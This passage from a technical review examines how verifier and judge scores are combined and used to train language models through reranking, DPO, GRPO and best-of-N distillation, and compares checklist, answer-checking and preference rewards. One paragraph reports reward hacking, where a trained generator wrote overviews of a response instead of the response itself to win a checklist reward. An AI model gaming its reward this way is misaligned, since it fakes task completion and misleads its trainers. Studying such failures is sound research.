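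Suppose a developer unknowingly adds a copy of A as a fourth verifier. When A accepts an answer, the posterior rises from 0.30 to 0.56. The copy's acceptance adds no information, but a formula that treats the copy as independent multiplies the odds by 3 again and gives 0.79. In the earlier case where A and C accepted and B rejected, the copy would raise the posterior from 0.28 to 0.54, and an answer that is probably wrong would be accepted.

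A copy also distorts the reliability estimates, because A and its copy always agree and the method counts agreement as a sign of accuracy. Applying the earlier calculation to A, the copy and B gives d(A) = 1.09, which is impossible because two rates can't differ by more than 1. It also cuts d(B) from 0.60 to 0.33. As a result, the combined score gives more weight to A and less to B, the only independent check on it.

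Real verifiers are not exact copies, but they can be surprisingly close. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

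k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

However many judges with this correlation a developer adds, the result can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

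Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items that divided people. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The figure was 1.99 on a separate task, picking the better of two answers to a prompt.

Weighting judges by accuracy, or by reliability estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the performance gap between these judges and judges who vote independently. A third method, which set the weights using correlations between judges, closed about 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

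Combining verifiers worked better in the Weaver data, where a plain average of all the verifiers beat the best single one with the larger generator. That pool mixes judges with reward models trained on different data and objectives, so it may contain more independent information. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.03 between verifiers' scores. But large positive and negative correlations can cancel out to an average near zero, and Lee and colleagues found both among the reward models, even when they looked at correct and wrong answers separately.

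FUSE adjusts each verifier's cut-off until the votes come as close as possible to a pattern that independent verifiers would produce. It then uses the votes of pairs and groups of three to estimate, without labels, each verifier's reliability and the share of correct answers. For each answer, it computes a posterior from every group of three verifiers and averages the results, which avoids multiplying dozens of votes together as if they were all independent. Finally, it fits a logistic regression to these averages and uses it to choose an answer.

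How much weighting helps depends on the verifiers. On 123 problems based on International Mathematical Olympiad material, nine verifiers had similar accuracy and nearly independent errors. A plain average and FUSE both reached 63.8%, ahead of Weaver at 62.1% and logistic regression at 60.2%. Unequal weights help little when verifiers are equally good and make different mistakes, and estimating the weights adds error.

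Results were worse on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. Lee and colleagues kept only questions for which at least one of 50 answers from Gemini 3 Pro was correct, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. The first answer was correct 52.1% of the time. A plain average of seven verifiers scored 51.4%, Weaver 51.2%, FUSE 54.3% and the best single verifier 53.5%. Combining scores can't add information that is missing from all of them, and here it selected a wrong answer for nearly half the questions even though a correct one was available.

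### Combining scores within one verifier

A single prompted judge also produces more information than its final score. When it rates an answer from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each possible score and normally outputs the most probable one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability.

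Suppose a judge gives one answer a 20% chance of scoring 3, a 50% chance of scoring 4 and a 30% chance of scoring 5. For another answer, the chances are 40%, 50% and 10%. The answers tie if we use the most probable score, which is 4 for both, but the first wins if we use the expected score, which is 4.1 for the first and 3.7 for the second.

Kwok and colleagues then average over repeated scorings and over separate criteria. The full formula is

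R = (1 / CK) × Σ over criteria × Σ over repeats × Σ over scores of p(v) × φ(v),

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p(v) is the probability of score token v, and φ(v) is the number that the token stands for. The judge sees two attempts in the same prompt but gives each its own score.

They tested each part on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents do by typing commands into a computer. Accuracy here means how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task.

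| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens used, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated scorings, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from any one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Each row varies one setting, so the gains can't simply be added together.

Much of the expected score's benefit comes from breaking ties. With a single scoring, the ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs, while the expected score never tied. On one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the ordinary judge ranked the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 scorings and tied in the other 88. The expected score ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times on the same five-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale, but the rest of the time it ranked the wrong attempt higher, which the ordinary judge never did. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given about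 56 correct choices, so the probabilities did contain useful information.

Averaging sixteen independent scores from the same judge cuts the variance of its random error to a sixteenth and the typical size of that error to a quarter. It doesn't change any consistent bias, and neither does collecting more human comparisons. Combining different models can improve accuracy more than rescoring with one. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues scored answers with their best reward model under five different prompts, accuracy averaged 77.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.2% for a single score. The five best reward models together averaged 82.3%, although picking those five required labels.

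Separate criteria help when one broad question covers several narrower ones. Kwok and colleagues split the question of whether an attempt was correct into three: whether it met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. The judge used expected scores, repeats and all three criteria to choose among five attempts per task by GPT-5.5. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%; a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. Kwok and colleagues also tried using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning.

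Their three criteria count equally, while the rubric score of Gunjal and colleagues weights them:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. These weights differ in kind from Weaver's. A rubric weight expresses how much a criterion matters, while Weaver's weights depend on how reliable a verifier is. A criterion can be very important and very hard to judge, and the formula makes no allowance for that. In the earlier chest-pain rubric, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, one mistaken verdict on the first criterion moves the score by 0.5.

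A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting other criteria. An answer that lists the warning signs in plain language but never urges emergency care scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. An answer that only urges emergency care also scores 0.5. Both would get the same reward, though a doctor would not consider them equally good. If a criterion is essential, its author has to give it a weight larger than all the others combined or make it a separate condition that an answer must pass.

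A verifier can also combine different ways of checking the same answer. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one check that follows a maths solution from the question to the answer, and another that works backwards from the answer to see whether it satisfies the question. Both can run code, and each ends with a true-or-false verdict. The probability of "true" is the score. When a 4-billion-parameter verifier chose from 128 solutions, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 79.0%, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The difference comes from the use of code and the verifier's training as well as from checking in both directions.

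### The cost of a combined score

Scoring 100 answers with 33 verifiers takes 3,300 judgements per question. That may be acceptable for a few important questions, but reinforcement learning requires scores for new answers at every step.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, with 396 million parameters, to imitate Weaver. It takes a question and an answer together and predicts Weaver's posterior, so training it requires no further labels. They trained it on 80% of the questions in a benchmark and tested it on the rest, where it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper gives the reduction in computation as 97.3% in one place and 99.97% in another. It also reports that the full pool uses 35.35 exaFLOPs per question and the small model uses 1.01 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), which implies a reduction of about 97%.

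The small model needs many examples of the same kind of question. Trained on 80% of each benchmark, it averaged 86.0% across the four benchmarks. With 20% the average was 75.3%, and with 5% it was 68.4%, no better than taking the generator's first answer. It seems to learn how to score a particular benchmark more than how to recognise correct answers in general. That could be a problem in training, where the generator's answers gradually change and the small model would have to score kinds of answer that Weaver never labelled.

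All of Weaver's reported gains come from choosing among finished answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that its scores could also provide better labels for RLHF on maths and reasoning, but they leave training a generator on those scores to future work.

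## Turning a ranking of answers into training

Picking the best of several finished answers leaves the generator unchanged. To train it, a developer has to decide which answers it should learn from and how strongly. Suppose a generator writes five answers to one prompt, and a verifier scores them 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. Four common training methods use these scores differently:

| Score | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Best-versus-worst DPO | GRPO advantage | Best-of-4 distillation, target probability |
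|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | imitate | preferred | +1.5 | 59.0% |
| 0.70 | – | – | +0.5 | 28.0% |
| 0.60 | – | – | 0 | 10.4% |
| 0.50 | – | – | −0.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.30 | – | rejected | −1.5 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the generator can write only these five answers, each with a probability of 20%.

### Fine-tuning on the best answer

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards four of the answers and applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the one that scored 0.90. The winning margin has no effect, so the update would be the same if the runner-up had scored 0.89.

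With an exact-answer rule, several answers can tie for the top score, and developers often keep all the correct ones. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, also known as RAFT, in which developers sample several answers per prompt, keep those with the highest reward, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat with the updated model. STaR, a similar method from 2022, restarted fine-tuning from the original pretrained model in every round. For difficult problems, it put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write the reasoning.

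Repeated rounds of this kind are a form of expert iteration, in which a search finds better answers than the generator usually produces and the generator learns to imitate them. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) applies this approach outside language models, to a model that chooses actions in a simulator. Each round runs a best-of-100 search on 1,000 new problems and fine-tunes the model on the results.

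One weakness is that easy prompts supply most of the data. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this to sampling the same number of answers for every prompt. With 16 answers each, a prompt that the generator gets right 75% of the time yields about 12 correct answers. A prompt with a 5% success rate yields fewer than one on average, and none 44% of the time.

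Training only on good answers also makes the generator less varied. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT improved a generator faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 to 200 updates. But the variety of its answers fell quickly, which limited the range of solutions it could reach by sampling, and GRPO eventually overtook RAFT.

### Pairing a good answer with a bad one

DPO trains on a preferred answer and a rejected one, and a verifier can choose both. Usually these are the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, here 0.90 and 0.30, whether the scores come from a reward model or a checklist. DPO then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The three middle answers are not used, and the size of the gap between the two scores has no effect because the scores don't appear in the loss.

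An exact-answer rule only marks answers right or wrong, so it doesn't identify a single best or worst one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, therefore paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped prompts whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. *BEACON* (2025) samples up to 16 answers per prompt and also drops prompts whose answers all have the same score.

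Sampling more answers per prompt should improve the best one, but it also makes the worst one more extreme. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that the results of training on the best and worst answers stopped improving or got worse. They then picked answers at seven points in each prompt's range of scores and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from rejecting an answer about two standard deviations below the mean score instead of the worst one.

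Pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean gave one 8-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The conventional method scored about 3 points lower. Pairing two good answers, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that earlier work disagrees about whether the two answers should differ greatly or only slightly. These results favour a large but not extreme difference.

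The best-versus-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers is probably so bad that the generator learns little from telling it apart from the best. In their final recipe, the preferred answer is the best of all the samples and the rejected answer is the worst of a random five. With normally distributed scores, the worst of five is typically only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so this only roughly approximates the point they had identified.

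DPO also depends on which answers the generator writes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss does not directly raise the probability of an excellent answer that is missing from the pairs. If the generator could have written an answer scoring 0.98 but didn't in its five attempts, DPO does not directly make that answer more likely.

### Using every score in GRPO

GRPO learns from all five answers. Their average score is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.20, which gives the advantages in the table. This calculation removes only the overall level and scale of the scores, so their relative gaps stay the same. For example, 0.90 is twice as far above 0.70 as 0.70 is above 0.60, and the same is true of their advantages.

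Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with Reinforce, an older algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw reward, to find out why GRPO succeeds. They gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, Reinforce pushes the generator away from all of them without pushing it toward a better one. Such prompts did significant harm, and most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce came from ignoring them. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, made very little difference.

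### Imitating best-of-N

Best-of-N multiplies the cost of every answer by N. Distillation trains the generator to produce similar results in a single attempt. Its target is the probability that each possible answer would win a best-of-N selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give this as

P(answer wins) = F^N − G^N,

where F is the probability that a random answer from the starting generator scores no higher than this one, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With N = 4, the 0.90 answer wins with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, and the 0.30 answer with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Only the order of the scores matters, but every answer has a place in the target.

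In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) combine two methods to approach this target. They fine-tune the generator on best-of-N winners, as in rejection sampling. Fine-tuning alone lagged behind in their tests, and they say it can spread probability too widely, so they add reinforcement learning with log F as the reward. From best to worst, the five answers would get rewards of 0, −0.22, −0.51, −0.92 and −1.61. The gap is 0.69 between the two worst answers and 0.22 between the two best, so this reward mainly discourages bad answers.

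A large N makes the target difficult to estimate, so Sessa and colleagues apply best-of-N repeatedly with a small N. In the example, best-of-2 gives the top answer a probability of 36%. Applying best-of-2 again to the new distribution raises this to 59%, the same as best-of-4, and seven rounds would target best-of-128. Their final algorithm needs only three answers per prompt at each step, one from the current generator and two from a slowly updated copy of it. Google DeepMind used it in 2024 for Gemma 1.1 and two related families of open models. *Faster WIND* (2024) later proposed a quicker version of iterated distillation.

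*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation can only make the generator as good as best-of-N applied to the starting generator. The paper also describes instead training the generator for use with best-of-N, which is still applied after training. The generator then learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because only one of the N answers has to be good.

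Imitating winners can also be unstable if the scorer changes during training. *FASTER* (2026) tried this approach with models that choose continuous actions instead of words, and imitation did substantially worse than the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to the scorer still learning, so the best action kept changing. A fixed verifier avoids this problem.

### How far best-of-N moves the generator

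Best-of-N changes the distribution of answers without changing the generator, and KL divergence can measure that change. Beirami and colleagues proved that this divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm. Many papers had assumed that this was the exact value. They also proved that best-of-N beats a single answer from the starting generator at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as measured by the scores used for selection.

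| N | KL divergence, at most | Win rate against one answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 99% |

The formula is nearly exact when the generator rarely writes the same answer twice, as with long texts. In the example with only five possible answers, the KL divergence for N = 4 is 0.61 nats, slightly below the bound.

The difference can be much larger. Beirami and colleagues describe a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N can at most return the good one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The same limit applies to a pass/fail verifier that accepts half of a generator's answers, if ties are broken at random. Best-of-100 would then move the distribution by at most 0.69 nats rather than 3.62.

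The bound also helps relate reranking to RLHF. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N solves the RLHF objective when the reward is essentially log F and the KL penalty has strength β = 1/(N − 1). A larger N therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, and a very large N can cause over-optimisation. The bound doesn't limit a generator trained over many rounds, because each round starts where the last one ended.

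### Why the spacing of scores matters in training

Reranking depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them, adding 5 or squaring them (if they are positive) leaves the same answer on top. Best-versus-worst DPO and best-of-N distillation also depend only on the order. A recipe that uses the answer two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one does depend on the spacing between scores, although the DPO loss itself does not.

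Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the score values. In the RLHF objective, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best solution as halving the KL penalty. GRPO removes the effect of this scaling by dividing by the standard deviation, but changes in the relative gaps between scores still affect training. Squaring the five scores keeps their ranking but changes them to 0.81, 0.49, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.09, and the advantages become +1.68, +0.37, −0.16, −0.62 and −1.27. Training now discourages the middle answer, which previously had an advantage of zero.

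Scores that are too close together can also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that grows in proportion to variance^(−1/3) as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Dividing every reward by 10 divides the variance by 100, which raises this bound by a factor of about 4.6 if everything else stays the same. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal however close together its scores are.

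They tested this on a generator with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model to stand in for true quality. One training reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of the generator's own answer pairs correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate reward improved true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones.

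The experiment used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and ran for only six passes through the data. In longer runs, true quality plateaued earlier with the inaccurate rewards and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed between generators. A verifier that clearly separates a weak generator's answers may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger generator's.

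### How the methods compare

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on maths problems with known answers, using four answers per prompt for both RAFT and GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of test problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT with corrections | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
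| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce without uniform groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

The corrections to RAFT reweight answers from a slightly older version of the generator and clip large updates. With these corrections, training on correct answers alone came within a point of GRPO, so the wrong answers added surprisingly little for these models. One reason may be that a wrong final number doesn't show which steps of a solution were bad. The last row drops every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.

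Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that fresh answers matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model offline, on answers collected once before training, and online, on new answers from the current generator at every step. They also tested intermediate schedules that refreshed the generator every 5, 10 or 100 steps. On 500 maths problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.9% with a refresh every 100 steps. Online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%.

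The pattern was similar on chat prompts, where a preference reward model chose the best and worst answers. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 83.1% for online DPO and 75.2% for GRPO. On another chat benchmark, with a different judge, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO scored 50.4.

The weaker result for iterative DPO in Xiong and colleagues' study doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the models and training code were different. They report that GRPO became the default in many open projects inspired by DeepSeek-R1, often without justification. It was still in use in 2026, for instance by Fan and colleagues. The two comparisons give little reason to think GRPO is the only good option.

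### Adding a verifier score to an existing reward

An exact-answer reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. A more detailed verifier can still rank those answers. Kwok and colleagues tested this with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which averages over a judge's possible scores. They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 16 answers per prompt. The reward for each answer combined correctness, format and the verifier's score for the reasoning, which had a weight of 0.1.

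Averaged over three runs, the generator needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. The verifier's small weight may understate its influence. If all 16 answers are wrong and equally well formatted, any differences in reward come from the verifier. An implementation of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation would then scale those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small the verifier's weight.

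The gain was larger in robotics. Kwok and colleagues trained a robot-control model on one simulated task involving ketchup, where the ordinary reward depended on success. A verifier scored the robot's progress at ten frames from each attempt. By default, they added these scores to the reward only for successful attempts. The added scores raised the final success rate from 69% to 76%, averaged over five runs, and the ordinary reward alone took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach success rates between 20% and 60%.

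Both figures count training steps and leave out the compute used to run the verifier. In both cases, the reward still included a reliable check of success. The results therefore support supplementing such a check with a verifier, but they don't show how well the verifier's scores would work alone or in place of human preferences.

### Why it may help to learn a verifier first

Human preferences can train a generator directly, through offline DPO, or train a reward model that then scores the generator's new answers. The second approach usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches give the same result under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that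 can represent exactly the same functions as the generator.

They explain the difference in practice by arguing that checking is often simpler than generating. For example, it is easier to recognise a good summary than to write one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of preferences may be enough to learn a good verifier but not a good generator. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among generators that are optimal for some simple verifier, a much smaller set than all possible generators.

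The main experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared their summaries with ones written by people. All the training used the DPO loss and the same human data. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst. A model with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of comparisons after offline DPO and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. With online DPO in place of the second pass, it won 59.3%.

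Two further results support the explanation. First, a reward model much smaller than the generator was almost as good at picking summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Second, the benefit of online training nearly disappeared when the researchers made generating about as easy as checking. In one test they used two-word summaries, and the win rate was 21.9% offline and 23.2% online. In another they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A verifier would have to know the reference text to compute the score, and a generator that knew the text could copy it. The scores were 0.354 offline and 0.352 online.

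The researchers also tested five other explanations and argue that none accounts for the difference. Still, all the evidence comes from fairly small models and variations on one task, and shortening a summary to two words changes more than the relative difficulty of checking it. The "verifier" was a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, so the experiments compare two ways of using preferences. They do not show whether a verifier with a different source of labels would train a better generator.

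## Verifier signals and preference reward models compared in training

An ideal comparison would train two copies of one generator on the same prompts with the same algorithm, one on verifier scores and the other on scores from a preference reward model. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers used very different verifiers and partly because they tested different skills.

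### Checklists and preference reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions, on real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They gave each of 130,000 requests its own checklist. To write each checklist, they had four small models attempt the request and gave the attempts to a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which listed the ways a response could fail as yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100.

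The generator wrote two responses to each request. The 72-billion-parameter judge model scored each response 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged those scores. If a program could check the item exactly, the judge model also wrote that program, and the researchers averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's average score.

For example, one request is for a sentence with the word "dense". Its checklist covers whether the word appears (weight 100) and whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). If the judge's average on the first item is 90 and the program returns 100, the item scores the mean, 95. If the second item scores 60, the response gets (100 × 95 + 75 × 60) / 175 = 80. The response with the higher score became the preferred one in a DPO pair. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most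 on at least one item.

In early runs, the trained generator sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking. They therefore added the same criterion to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It requires a response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. The final reward therefore included something close to a judgement of overall quality alongside the narrower checks.

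For comparison, the researchers built DPO pairs from the same requests with two preference reward models, ArmoRM and an earlier model in the Skywork series. They also used the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, again averaging 25 scores.

| Source of the DPO pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
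| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

IFEval uses programs to check constraints on format and wording. InFoBench measures the share of requirements that a response meets, and the FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet all their requirements. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares each response with one from a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length.

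Only the checklist improved all five scores, but some of its gains were small. On IFEval it gained 0.1 points under the strict scoring used in the table and 2.3 points under more lenient scoring. On InFoBench, ArmoRM came within a point of the checklist. On AlpacaEval, the Skywork model gained 5.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the checklist.

The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it changes little except the checklist. The checklist added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench, so a large judge was not enough by itself. One of the researchers' examples is a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish gave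 both 100.

The comparison with the reward models is less controlled. The judge had 72 billion parameters, while the reward models had 27 billion and 8 billion. Each source of labels also selected its own 40% of the pairs, so the generators were trained on different pairs as well as different labels.

Checklists helped most on FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer should cover. The success rate on these rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with the Skywork model lowered it to 52.8%. The benefit depended on the starting model. With the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had no instruction training, the checklist method reached 51.7% on FollowBench, below the 55.8% from ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

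### Answer checking and preference reward models

Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change both the prompts and the reward, so they can't show which one caused any difference in results. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no post-training, on 5,000 prompts per run.

Some runs used competition maths problems, others questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering), and others open-ended chat prompts. The maths and web prompts came with reference answers. A rule checked the final answers to the maths problems, and a small language model compared those for the web questions with the references. The alternative reward was the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference reward model by Liu and colleagues. It scored whole responses without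 a reference answer.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Preference reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Answer checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Preference reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
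| Chat | Preference reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The two runs on maths problems used the same prompts in the same order, so only the reward differed. Their final MATH500 scores differed by one point, or five of the 500 problems. Repeating another run with a new random seed changed its MATH500 score by two points, so the one-point gap could be due to chance. The run trained with the checker scored slightly higher on AIME, a set of harder competition problems.

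The reward mattered more on the web prompts, where the preference reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval. Answers to these questions can probably differ more in explanation and style than solutions to competition problems. Unlike the answer checker, the preference reward model can reward such differences.

The model trained on chat prompts with the preference reward model scored 79.2 on MATH500, close to the 79.8 of the model trained with the answer checker, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths. It scored far higher on AlpacaEval, which tests conversation, at 61.2 against 29.9. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may encode some aspects of correctness. A little reinforcement learning of almost any sensible kind probably also brings out abilities the base model already has. A run on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to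 76.4, enough to account for more than half of the total gain.

Other generators also scored higher on AlpacaEval after training on chat prompts with the preference reward model than after training on maths with the answer checker. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.6 with the reward model and 35.6 with the checker, and an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.1 and 23.3. Training with the checker on more data didn't close the gap. An existing model trained with the same checker on 230,000 web prompts scored 30.3.

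However, these verifiers check only the final answer. The experiment is strong evidence that answer checking can't replace preferences in conversation, but it doesn't test an aggregate of rubric judgements, which can reward clarity, relevance or tone. Yin and colleagues didn't train on chat prompts with a verifier, because those prompts have no reference answers, but a rubric judge could have scored the responses.

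### Rubric judges on open-ended prompts

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a rubric judge with a preference reward model on open-ended prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and varied the reward between runs. One reward came from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 model that Yin and colleagues used. Another came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each response met the items of a rubric, following the method of Gunjal and colleagues.

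The third reward, their own method, compares responses with reference answers but needs no judge during training. Before training, a language model picks out the key points of each reference answer and a few keywords for each point. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The content score for each point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the response and the reference share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference has "rest, fluids, paracetamol" and the response has "fluids, paracetamol", the score is 2/3. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

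| Generator | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Preference reward model | 22.4 | 33.7 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| 3B | Rubric judge | 21.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 47.3 |
| 3B | Reference checks | 23.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| 7B | Preference reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| 7B | Rubric judge | 31.6 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 49.5 |
| 7B | Reference checks | 33.6 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 54.6 |

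The rubric judge and the preference reward model nearly tied. For the larger generator, the rubric judge averaged 37.2 over these four benchmarks and a fifth, and the preference reward model averaged 37.3. The preference reward model did slightly better on the two chat benchmarks at both sizes, and the rubric judge did slightly better on IFEval. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but Viswanathan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different algorithm and different models.

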